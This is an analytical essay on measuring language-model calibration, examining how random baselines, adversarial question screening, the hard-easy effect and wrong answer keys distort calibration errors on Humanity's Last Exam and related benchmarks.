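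On GSM8k the ranking reversed. o1 and o3-mini, which had the largest calibration errors on HLE, had errors of 4 points. They gave nearly every answer 100% confidence, which was almost right because the test was so easy. o3 had the largest error because it was underconfident. Its mean confidence was about 13 points too low, but its calibration error was 24 points, so it was more underconfident on some answers than on others. A model that was 45 points underconfident on 28% of its answers and perfectly calibrated on the rest would produce the same two figures.

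Han and colleagues then changed the prompt slightly, asking models to explain their confidence as well as their answer. o3's calibration error on GSM8k fell from 24 points to 9, and its mean confidence rose to 90%, while its accuracy hardly moved. The new wording eliminated its confidence scores between 0% and 50%. But o3 still did not write the explanations that the prompt asked for, so it remains unclear why the change worked. For the other three models the reported errors stayed the same. (One of those figures must contain a mistake. o1's accuracy appears as 93.3% with a mean confidence of 100%, which would make its calibration error at least 6 points, but the reported error is 4.)

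A few extra words in a prompt made a difference of 15 points, which is more than the whole range of overconfidence possible on a nearly solved test. Comparisons between models that received different prompts may therefore be misleading.

Comparing results on the two tests shows how much a model's confidence responds to difficulty, which neither test's calibration error shows on its own. From HLE to GSM8k, o3's accuracy rose by 76 points and its mean confidence by 29. For o4-mini the increases were 79 and 22 points, and for o1 they were 88 and 7. All the models were more confident on the easier test, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that they were not completely uncalibrated. By this comparison, the newer models' confidence responded more to difficulty than o1's did, though still much too little.

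One limit the paper acknowledges is that it used stated confidence with a fixed prompt for most of the study. Answer frequency is better calibrated on SimpleQA, but according to the paper it takes 100 times the compute on hard reasoning questions. The paper also suggests testing models on questions of intermediate difficulty, where neither constant high nor constant low confidence would do well.

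### What random confidence should score

The error of a model whose confidence is unrelated to its correctness follows from a short calculation. At every level of confidence its accuracy is the same, $a$, so the gap at confidence $c$ is $c-a$. Averaging the squared gaps gives

$$(\text{calibration error})^2 = (\text{mean confidence}-a)^2 + \text{variance of confidence}.$$

Random numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a mean of $1/2$ and a variance of $1/12$, so

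$$\text{random baseline}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}+\left(\frac{1}{2}-a\right)^2}.$$

This formula gives the 41 points expected for o3, but Han and colleagues reported 36. Their other three baselines are also 4 to 6 points too low.

The copy of the scoring code in PyTorch-OOD would omit the last bin. If that bin holds 100 answers, omitting it lowers o3's baseline only to 38. But the last bin also takes any leftover answers, so if a single response is missing, the 2,499 answers make 24 bins instead of 25, and the last one holds 199. Omitting that bin lowers the baseline to 35.5. The fourth column below gives the range for last bins of 199 down to 100 answers, using o3-mini's smaller total of about 2,150 questions.

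| Model | Accuracy | Random baseline, all bins | Random baseline, last bin omitted | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 41.4 | 35.5 to 38.4 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 43.0 | 37.0 to 39.9 | 39 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 46.6 | 39.4 to 42.9 | 42 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 51.0 | 44.5 to 47.7 | 45 |

All four reported baselines are inside these ranges and well below the values for a complete calculation. An omitted last bin is therefore enough to explain the difference, provided that a few of o3's and o1's responses were missing. For o3, the number missing could be anywhere from one to about 35. This remains an inference because Scale AI did not publish the number of responses it scored.

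The omission does not change the comparison between o3 and random numbers much, because the same code produced both figures. But comparing a calibration error from code that skips a bin with a random baseline from the formula is misleading. It would make o3's error of 34 look 7 points better than random, although the difference is 2 when the same code computes both.

### Low confidence on very hard tests

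A random baseline is also easy to beat. At o3's accuracy on HLE, a model that gave every answer 50% confidence would have a calibration error of about 30 points, lower than both o3's and the random baseline's. If it gave every answer 20% confidence, the error would be less than 1 point. In both cases, the model's confidence would not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

This is the reverse of what happens on a nearly solved test, where constant high confidence is almost free. The next table gives the calibration error of three models whose confidence contains no information about their answers:

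| Accuracy | Always 100% | Always 50% | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 97 | 47 | 55 |
| 20% | 80 | 30 | 42 |
| 55% | 45 | 5 | 29 |
| 96% | 4 | 46 | 54 |

Two more hypothetical models show how this can affect a comparison. Each answers 2,500 very hard questions and gets 500 right. Model F gives 20% confidence on every question, so its calibration error is zero. Model G gives 90% on 500 questions and gets 300 of them right, then gives 40% on the other 2,000 and gets 200 right. It is 30 points too confident in both groups, so its calibration error is 30 points. Model G's confidence is still useful for finding right answers, because its 90% answers are right six times as often as its 40% answers. Subtracting 30 points from its confidence would make it perfectly calibrated, but no such adjustment could make Model F's confidence useful, because it is the same for every question.

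A developer could therefore lower a model's calibration error on HLE by training it to express less confidence on any question that looks like it came from an expert-level exam. That might be an improvement if the model had been very overconfident, but it would not mean the model had learned to tell which of its answers are wrong.

### Baselines and measures that expose both problems

The simplest check is to compare a model's calibration error with the error that constant confidence would produce at the same accuracy. On a nearly solved test, the constant should be 100%. If the model does no better than that, its small error is no evidence of self-knowledge. On a very hard test, the constant should be a low percentage. The strictest constant is the model's own accuracy, which always gives an error of zero. No calibration error can be lower than that, so a separate measure of discrimination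 is necessary.

Shuffling gives a fairer baseline than uniform random numbers. The evaluator randomly reassigns the model's own confidence values among its answers, then recomputes the calibration error. This preserves the values' mean and spread but removes their connection to the answers. If the real error is clearly lower than the shuffled one, the model's confidence tracked correctness. The formula above gives the expected shuffled error without simulation, except for the small amount that chance adds in each bin.

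For the Brier score, the matching baseline is $a(1-a)$, the score of a model that always states its average accuracy. The table applies these checks to the four models:

| | Model D | Model E | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96% | 96% | 20% | 20% |
| Calibration error | 3 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Error after shuffling | 3 | 10 | 0 | 36 |
| Brier score | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.160 | 0.210 |
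| Brier score of constant confidence | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Shuffling makes no difference to Models D and F, because their confidence never varies, but it raises the errors of Models E and G. Model E has the better Brier score on the easy test. On the hard test, Model F does, because Model G's overconfidence worsens its score more than its discrimination improves it. The more informative model has the higher AUROC on both tests, but Model G's AUROC would still be 0.75 if the model were perfectly calibrated.

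On HLE, one way of obtaining confidence can have far less calibration error than another but be only slightly better at discriminating between right and wrong answers. Wizwand's *Confidence Calibration on HLE (test)*, a table of published results, lists stated confidence with an ECE of 66 points and an AUROC of 0.61. A method labelled HTC has an ECE of only 3 points, but its AUROC is 0.64.

Some discrimination measures also saturate. The AURRA function in PyTorch-OOD ranks answers from most to least confident, computes the accuracy of the top answer, the top two, the top three and so on, and averages the results. It suits a user who plans to keep only the most confident answers. But a model whose confidence is uninformative gets an AURRA close to its overall accuracy, so on the 500-question test Model D gets 0.96 and Model E about 0.99. Their AUROCs differ by 0.41.

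AUROC does not depend on accuracy in this way, but it needs enough right and wrong answers to compare. At 3% accuracy, HLE would give only 75 right answers, and at 97% only 75 wrong ones. Questions that a model gets right about half the time give the most pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, and they leave room for both overconfidence and underconfidence. But the next model may nearly solve a set of questions that is this hard for the current one.

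## How choosing questions that models fail raises measured overconfidence

Test makers can keep a test difficult for longer by including only questions that current models get wrong. HLE did this, and Wei and colleagues selected SimpleQA's questions by testing them on GPT-4. But even a perfectly calibrated model can look very overconfident on questions chosen because models failed them.

### How the organisers built HLE

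Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions to HLE, with $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* lists GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 as the screening models, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. Every model had to fail an exact-answer question, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, since that might be a lucky guess.

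The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped contributors improve their questions, and about 6,000 candidates remained after this round. In a second round, organisers and trained reviewers approved the final questions. The public set has 2,500 questions, and the organisers keep others private.

Questions that models fail are not always difficult for people. The first-round instructions for HLE, published by Phan and colleagues, allowed questions below graduate level if the models could not answer them. The second round was stricter, and its scoring guide put "Easy questions models got wrong" below the grade needed for inclusion. A question could also get through because its answer key was wrong. When Zhai and colleagues corrected HLE, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 points.

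### What screening does to a calibrated model

Suppose Model H answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence each and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. A test maker then keeps only the 200 questions Model H got wrong. If Model H gives the same answers with the same confidence, its accuracy on this test is 0%, so it looks 80 points overconfident.

Model J also gives 80% confidence on all 1,000 questions and gets 800 right, but its mistakes are unrelated to Model H's. It gets about 160 of the 200 remaining questions right and still looks calibrated.

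Most pairs of models fall between these extremes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' errors (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they are identical), Model J's expected accuracy on the remaining questions is $0.8(1-\rho)$. Its confidence is still 80%, so

$$\text{overconfidence} = 0.8 - 0.8(1-\rho) = 0.8\rho.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, Model J would look 40 points overconfident even though it took no part in the screening.

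Errors can overlap simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a pool of 10,000 questions contains 7,500 ordinary ones, which every model has a 95% chance of getting right, and 2,500 tricky ones, on which the chance is 35%. The models cannot tell the two kinds apart, so they give 80% confidence on everything. They are right 80% of the time overall, so they are calibrated. Apart from the difference in difficulty, their errors are independent. The table gives the expected result for a model that did not take part in the screening, when the test maker keeps only questions that all the screening models failed:

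| Screening models | Questions left | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 80% | 0 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 46% | 34 points |
| 2 | 1,075 | 36% | 44 points |
| 4 | 446 | 35% | 45 points |

After two screening models, almost all the remaining questions are tricky. Adding more makes the test shorter but barely changes the overconfidence.

If a screening model repeated its earlier answers on the finished test, it would get nothing right. If it worked out each answer afresh, it would do as well as the other models. Real models do some of both, and Phan and colleagues attribute part of the screening models' accuracy on HLE to their not always giving the same answer to a question.

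### How much models' mistakes overlap

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) measured how much a model's score drops when that model helps screen the questions. Li simulated panels of screening models using stored test results. On BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, a member of an eight-model panel scored 4.1 points lower than it would have if an outside model had taken its place. On MMLU the loss was 6.5 points. The loss was smaller with larger panels, falling to 0.4 points on BigCodeBench with 96 models.

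Some of the loss also appeared in answers and models that were not used for screening. When Li screened with answers to one version of the BigCodeBench prompts and scored answers to another, panel members still lost 1.2 points. When half of an eight-model panel came from one line of models, models from that line outside the panel lost about 0.7 points more than similar models from other lines.

Li measured accuracy rather than calibration, but if a model's confidence stays the same, each point of lost accuracy adds a point of overconfidence. These losses include only the extra accuracy that models lose by being on the panel or related to a model on it. They leave out the loss that all models share because the remaining questions are harder, which was 34 points or more in the example above. HLE's rule was also stricter than the ones Li simulated, because it rejected an exact-answer question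 after a single right answer.

Removing the questions that one model finds easy can greatly lower other models' scores too. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four language-understanding tests with 18 older models. On one of the tests, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after the researchers removed the questions the strongest model found easy. Models built on the same base as the filtering model usually fell furthest in the rankings.

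More recent language models also share many mistakes. According to *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models in one comparison failed the same 160 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with about 12,000 questions. If each model had an independent 50% chance of failing each question, the chance that all 37 would fail even one of the same questions would be about one in ten million. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models more often choose the same wrong answer when they come from the same developer or when they are more accurate. A test made up of questions that today's best models fail may therefore make other strong models look overconfident.

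### Screening models and other models on HLE

The share of questions rejected roughly indicates how much the screening models' errors overlapped. About 19% of attempted HLE questions passed the screening. If six equally accurate models made independent errors, each would have to be right about 24% of the time for all six to miss the same 19% of questions. With four models, the figure is 34%. Under these assumptions, an outside model of similar ability should score between 24% and 34% on HLE.

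Models outside the screening panel scored much lower. Phan and colleagues tested four (Grok 2, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini), which answered between 3% and 13% of the text-only questions correctly. This suggests that the models' errors overlapped heavily. Overlap also means that the screening models were probably right on more than 24% of the attempted questions, because models that answer the same questions correctly rule out fewer in total. The four screening models that Phan and colleagues tested averaged about 5% on the final text-only questions. If their confidence was similar on the rejected questions, selection added roughly 20 points or more to their measured overconfidence.

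This estimate has several weaknesses. Contributors could revise a question and try again, so one question could account for several attempts. The calculation also ignores the looser rule for multiple-choice questions, and the reviewers' choices affected how difficult the final test was. The screening prompt asked only for reasoning and a final answer, so the logs don't record how confident the models were on the rejected questions. The organisers could find out by giving the same models a sample of those questions again and asking for their confidence.

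Comparing calibration errors gives weaker evidence. On the text-only questions, the four screening models had an average error of 85.5 points, and the other four averaged 81. The selection effect would produce a difference in this direction, but most of the difference comes from DeepSeek-R1, whose error was 73. Its accuracy was within a point of o1's, so its lower error must come almost entirely from lower stated confidence. Grok 2, which was not a screening model, had the highest error of the eight, at 89 points.

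Other models outside the panel had similar results. Scale Labs reports accuracies of 4% to 6% and calibration errors of 77 to 83 points for Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Medium 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. These models were poorly calibrated either because they shared the screening models' mistakes or because they would have been overconfident on any difficult test.

Stronger models have lower errors, as expected if they can answer many of the questions that the screening models failed. GPT-5, for instance, had an accuracy of 25.3% and an error of 50 points. But higher accuracy for any reason leaves less room for overconfidence. Developers may also have trained newer models to state lower confidence, and they have had access to HLE's public questions since its release. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was only 4 points below GPT-5's, but its error was 22 points higher. Overlap with the screening models'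 mistakes affects the error through accuracy, so it cannot explain most of that difference.

### The hard-easy effect

Hard questions can produce overconfidence even if nobody has screened them against models. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues trace this finding to a 1977 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff.

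The effect appears whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. Suppose someone gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, but their confidence averages 80% on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. They are 10 points underconfident on the easy questions and 10 points overconfident on the hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, their average confidence and accuracy are both 70%.

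Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu argued in 1994 that random error in people's judgements can make them appear overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, even without any bias towards overconfidence. If stated confidence is partly noise, it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

Researchers can exaggerate the effect if they call a question hard because participants in the study got it wrong. The same mistakes then determine both difficulty and accuracy. In the extreme case, the 200 questions Model H failed count as hard and the other 800 as easy. Model H is then 80 points overconfident on the hard questions and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones, even though it is perfectly calibrated overall.

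In 2000, Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed studies that used two-option general-knowledge questions. The hard-easy effect almost disappeared when they allowed for this dependence and for the limits of the confidence scale, since someone who is certain of an answer can be overconfident but not underconfident. They also found that overconfidence differed between questions researchers had selected and representative samples of questions, and that difficulty alone did not explain the difference.

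### LifeEval, a test with adjustable difficulty

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty without defining it by the models' mistakes. Each question asks a model to guess a person's age at death to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years, given the person's sex and an age they have already reached. US life tables give the actual probability that the guess falls within that margin. Difficulty is 1 minus the highest probability that any guess could achieve.

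The researchers published their analysis plan in advance, and they tested 11 models on LifeEval and five other question sets. The LifeEval results differed sharply between the five reasoning models and the six ordinary chat models:

| | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Mean probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ECE | 3.7 points | 15.0 points |
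| Extra overconfidence per 10 points of difficulty | 1.7 points | 7.3 points |

The two groups guessed about equally well, and the best possible guesses would have averaged only 56.8%. But the chat models' confidence responded much less to difficulty. A value of 10 in the last row would mean confidence did not respond at all, and Claude Haiku 3 came very close to that. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest value, 0.5.

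On average across the models, confidence was too high at the one-year margin and too low at the 20-year margin. Sorting questions by the models' mistakes cannot have caused this, because the life tables determined the difficulty. Noise in the models' confidence and the limits of the scale could still have contributed. The effect was small among reasoning models, which shows that a large hard-easy effect is not inevitable.

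Across the six question sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, but this overconfidence depends on the mix of questions. Models were overconfident on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, where they scored an average of 58.6%. Most were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam. A study with more trivia and fewer puzzles would have found less overconfidence in the same models. Data cleaning also changed the mix. The researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form, which cut the LSAT set from 230 questions to 86.

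LifeEval is a narrow test, and the models may have seen the life tables in training, but other work also finds that models' confidence tracks difficulty too weakly. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested three older models on MMLU and GPQA and found them less sensitive to difficulty than people are. Asking for confidence first and for the answer in a separate prompt reduced the models' overconfidence. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that models taking a graduate economics exam rated the very hardest tasks as hard, but their difficulty ratings for the rest barely tracked their success rate.

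### Does the cause matter to users?

Phan and colleagues argue that models should recognise their uncertainty on HLE instead of giving confident wrong answers. People ask models hard questions, and a wrong answer given with 90% confidence can mislead them, regardless of the statistical reason for the overconfidence.

A good reply to the claim that the hard-easy effect is only an artefact is that someone who uses a model for logic puzzles gets overconfident answers, and the same model's underconfidence about science trivia doesn't help them. Overconfidence also affects practical work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had AI agents estimate whether finished coding tasks had succeeded. The expected calibration error was 42 points for a GPT model and 37 for a Claude model. Telling the agents to search for bugs first reduced these errors to 30 and 24 points.

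The reply works less well for the selection effect, because users ask questions before they know whether the model will fail. Someone who asked Model H all 1,000 questions would find its 80% confidence accurate. The 80 points of overconfidence would apply only to someone who saw just the questions it got wrong.

Something similar can happen in practice, for example if a company tries a cheap model first and sends a better model only the questions the cheap one fails. The more the two models' mistakes overlap, the more overconfident the better model would be on those questions. HLE's calibration errors are a reasonable guide to that situation, but they probably overstate how overconfident the same models would be on expert questions that nobody had screened.

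### Designing a fairer test

The simplest solution is to choose questions by a rule that does not depend on any model's answers, such as using every suitable question from a set of new exams, though many of these may be too easy for the best models. LifeEval avoids that problem because its designers can make any question harder by narrowing the margin. But it tests whether a model can judge a known kind of uncertainty, not whether it can recognize when it lacks expert knowledge, so it cannot replace a test like HLE.

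If test makers screen questions against models, they can also keep a random sample of the rejected ones. Suppose a test maker keeps the 200 questions that Model H failed and 50 of the 800 it got right. On these 250 questions, Model H has an accuracy of 20% and looks 60 points overconfident. But each of the 50 represents 16 questions from the original pool, so counting each one 16 times gives 800 right answers out of 1,000, and Model H is calibrated again. This correction works, but it increases the margin of error, because those 50 questions would largely determine the result for most models.

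Test makers can also score models other than the ones they used for screening. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a test's difficulty with the models that filtered it. Li recommends that test makers name the screening models, keep those models' results on every question, and report the scores of screening models and related models separately from the rest.

Reporting calibration by difficulty level would show whether a change comes from the model or from the questions. The levels need to be based on something other than the answers being scored, such as the success rate of human experts. A breakdown by question type also helps. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found large differences between types, and on "unknowable" questions models were often right far more than the 25% of the time they predicted.

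Such breakdowns matter more when a test changes over time. In September 2026, Scale Labs announced a new version of HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated edition of HLE, in which harder questions had replaced some easy ones. If a model got 90% of 250 easy questions right but only 30% of their replacements, with the same confidence on both, its measured overconfidence on a 2,500-question test would rise by 6 points even though the model had not changed.

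## How wrong answer keys inflate calibration error

When the answer key for a question is wrong, the grader counts a correct answer as an error. Models tend to be more confident when they are right, so many of these wrongly marked answers were given with high confidence, which makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

### The effect on a calibrated model

Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on each of 100 questions and gets 90 right, but the answer key is wrong for 20 of the 100 questions, chosen at random. The model answers about 18 of those 20 correctly, and the grader marks those answers wrong because they don't match the key. The model's measured accuracy falls to about 72%, so it looks about 18 points overconfident even though it is perfectly calibrated.

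If $w$ is the share of questions with wrong keys and $a$ is the model's true accuracy, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-w), \qquad \text{added overconfidence} = aw.$$

This assumes that the model's answer never matches a wrong key. Some answers will, especially on multiple-choice questions or when the model repeats the question writer's misconception, and each match offsets part of the effect.

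The added overconfidence grows with accuracy. If 20% of the keys are wrong, they add 18 points of overconfidence for answers that are right 90% of the time, but only 2 points for answers that are right 10% of the time. In a reliability diagram, a calibrated model's points would fall furthest below the diagonal at the highest confidence.

Wrong keys can also hide underconfidence. If a model gives 70% confidence on answers that are right 90% of the time, it is 20 points underconfident. If 20% of the keys are wrong, its measured accuracy is 72%, so its calibration error appears to be only 2 points.

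Wrong keys also lower measured discrimination. Model C from the first section gave 100% confidence on its 80 right answers and 90% on its 20 wrong ones, for a perfect AUROC of 1.00. If a random fifth of the keys were wrong, 16 of its right answers would count as errors, and its AUROC would fall to 0.78.

### Why hard tests collect wrong keys

Screening out questions that models answer correctly, as HLE's organisers did, removes a much larger share of sound questions than of faulty ones. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and the screening models solve 90% of the 950 sound ones. That leaves 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. About a third of the 145 remaining questions therefore have wrong keys.

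The stronger the screening models, the worse this gets. The next table keeps the share of wrong keys among submissions at 5%:

| Sound questions the models solve | Questions left out of 1,000 | Share with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |
| 99% | 60 | 84% |

About 19% of attempted HLE questions passed the screening. If 5% of attempts had wrong keys and all of those passed, about 26% of the questions that reached the human reviewers had wrong keys. The number left after review depended on how carefully the reviewers checked the answers.

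### FutureHouse's audit of chemistry and biology

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, compared the answers with published literature, and judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading. HLE's own reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

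HLE's team partially replicated the findings and said it hoped to set up a process for revising the test continuously. It had already run a public programme to find and remove major errors after the test's first release.

If all of those answers were wrong, a calibrated model with 90% confidence would score 64% on these questions and look 26 points overconfident. But "misleading" covers more than wrong keys, and a model can still match a misleading answer. The effect on the whole test would also be much smaller, because chemistry, biology and medicine make up only about 18% of HLE, so a 29% error rate in those subjects amounts to about 5% of all questions. The audit did not cover mathematics, which makes up 41%.

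### HLE-Verified

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged each question's wording, answer and reference solution. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts weighed the outside judgments and the models' attempts. They confirmed 668 questions without changes.

Two separate teams of experts then proposed repairs for questions that seemed fixable. Models generated further repairs, and internal experts chose among or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 revised questions and left 689 uncertain.

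Not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong keys, since some revisions changed only the reference solution, which has no effect on scores. The 689 uncertain questions are not necessarily faulty either. The repairs covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and many questions in other subjects were classed as uncertain because the team could not verify them.

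Among the questions that the first stage did not confirm, reviewers judged invalid 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% of those in biology and medicine. For one medical question, the key gave the reticular formation as the site of the damage that causes a complete oculomotor palsy (paralysis of a nerve that moves the eye). The correct site is the midbrain, which contains that nerve's nucleus.

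Zhai and colleagues tested eight models, which newer ones have since replaced, on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. Their table of results covers seven of them:

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Calibration error, all questions | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
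| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 55 → 46 | 14% → 48% | 70 → 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30% → 38% | 66 → 57 | 14% → 48% | 79 → 44 |

The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed. On the full set, each model's calibration error fell by almost as many points as its accuracy rose, with a difference of at most 2 points. This is expected if the models' confidence stayed about the same and only the grading improved.

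Even after the repairs, calibration errors were between 32 and 63 points. Wrong keys and faulty wording explain part of the overconfidence measured on HLE, but most of it remains.

The table also implies that about 26% of the text-only questions had a new wording or answer, because for five of the seven models, the accuracy gain on the full set is 26% of the gain on the revised questions.

### Do the repairs favour the models?

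One objection is that models helped with the repairs. If experts replaced a correct key with a wrong answer that most models give, measured accuracy would rise and calibration error would fall even though the test had become worse.

The procedure used by Zhai and colleagues offers some protection, because experts made the final decision and agreement among models was not treated as proof that an answer was correct. But the repair prompt showed a model other models' earlier responses, and experts could see that model's proposal before they decided. A question could also get another expert review if several strong models failed it, so the checks were less likely to catch a wrong key that the models happened to match.

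One published repair could be disputed on these grounds. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having one model draft tokens and another accept or reject them. The question was what acceptance rate to expect when both are the same model. The original key was "less than 1", because small numerical differences between computations on a graphics chip can change the result. The revised key is exactly 1, which is correct in theory. Someone who had tested this on real hardware might defend the original key, and the change favors models that answer from the textbook formula.

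Assuming 26% of the questions changed, a rough calculation from the scores suggests that all seven models did better on the repaired questions than on the unchanged ones. GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the unchanged questions and 52% on the repaired ones, and Grok 4.1 scored about 24% and 43%. Gemini 3 Pro had the smallest difference, 48% and 49%.

Either repairs that favoured models or the original screening would produce this pattern. HLE accepted an exact-answer question only if every screening model's answer failed to match the key, so a question with a wrong key could enter even if every model solved it. Once its key is corrected, such a question should be easier than the others. Both explanations may be partly true, and the scores cannot distinguish between them.

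A moderate bias toward answers that models give would not account for most of the change. If one in ten repairs had wrongly adopted such an answer, those errors would have added at most 2.6 points to accuracy on the full set, where the gains were 8 to 12 points. There is also no sign that the repairs particularly favoured Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose gain on the revised questions was the median of the seven models.

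A better test would compare repairs that experts made before seeing any model's answer with those that began as a model's proposal. If models scored much higher on the second group, even among questions of similar difficulty, the objection would be much stronger. Zhai and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### Confidence on flawed questions

Zhai and colleagues also tested whether models were less confident on flawed questions, by comparing each model's confidence in its answers before and after faulty wording was fixed. Mean confidence on these questions rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points, depending on the model, but it barely changed over the full set. The paper suggests that low confidence could help identify flawed questions.

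This result applies only to faulty wording. A model sees the question but not the key, so a wrong key cannot affect its confidence. If the question is clear and the model knows the answer, its confidence should be high, and the grader then records its correct answer as a confident error. To find wrong keys, evaluators should look for high confidence instead, particularly where several models give the same answer and it differs from the key. Experts must still check these questions, because models often make the same mistakes.

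The increases are also small compared with the overconfidence on the original versions of the revised questions, where calibration errors were 59 to 83 points. Even when missing or contradictory information made a question impossible to answer as written, the models were generally only slightly less confident.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

HLE-Rolling, the regularly updated edition of HLE, includes corrections as well as new questions. On September 22, 2026, the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes it as 500 reasoning and 500 knowledge questions. The company uses HLE-Diamond in version 5.0 of its index and lists the original HLE as a legacy test.

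Correcting the questions makes new scores more meaningful but harder to compare with old ones. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 points when Zhai and colleagues repaired the questions, with no change to the model. If a later model scored 36 on a cleaned version of HLE, a chart comparing it with GPT-5.2's original 45 would show a 9-point improvement that came entirely from the questions.

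A smaller test also has more random error. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error on overconfidence is about 3.1 points with 1,000 questions and 2.0 points with 2,500.

Evaluators can connect the old and new scores by running several older models on both versions. For HLE-Diamond, they may not need new answers. They could grade the models' saved answers to those 1,000 questions against the current key, as long as the wording has not changed. HLE-Rolling changes over time, so each score needs the date of the version used.

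### Expert keys can also be wrong

Even specialists who write questions about their own research make mistakes in the answer key. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, with solutions, from experts. At first, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to get several problems wrong that it had in fact solved. When the researchers consulted the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. After the experts corrected them, Astra's answers to all of these problems were right, and its score with web search was 49 out of 50.

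Chandra and colleagues do not say how many solutions changed. If three did, Astra would have scored 46 out of 50 under the original key, and three of its four apparent errors would have been mistakes in the key. If Astra had also given 98% confidence on every problem, the original key would have made it look 6 points overconfident when it was perfectly calibrated.

Even the remaining error is debatable. The problem asks for an equation that reproduces a given curve. No model solved it, and the researchers acknowledge that the solution involves some play on the terms in the prompt. They also found that two other problems did not fully specify their conventions, so they adjusted the answer key to accept the ones models had used.

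Checking a strong model's apparent errors is an efficient way to find wrong keys on a test like this one, because the answers are hard-to-guess numbers and a model is unlikely to match a wrong key by chance. The method works less well on multiple-choice questions, where chance matches are more common. It also can only raise the model's score, because nobody rechecks the answers that already match the key.

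### Estimating the noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest score a faultless model could get, given the errors in the answer key. If a share $w$ of the key's answers is wrong and a faultless model never matches them, the ceiling is $1-w$.

An evaluator can estimate the ceiling on measured accuracy by asking experts to solve a random sample of questions without seeing the key or any model's answer. If 40 of 200 sampled questions have wrong keys, the ceiling is about 80%, with a margin of error of 5.5 points.

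The audit sample needs to include questions that models were marked right on, because sampling only those marked wrong can overstate the share of wrong keys. In the first example of this section, the grader marked 28 answers wrong, and 20 of those questions had wrong keys. Auditing only these 28 would put the share of wrong keys at 71% instead of 20%.

High scores also limit how low the accuracy ceiling set by wrong answer keys can be. The best model scores about 80% on HLE-Diamond, so no more than about 20% of the benchmark's keys can be wrong unless the model matched some of the wrong ones.

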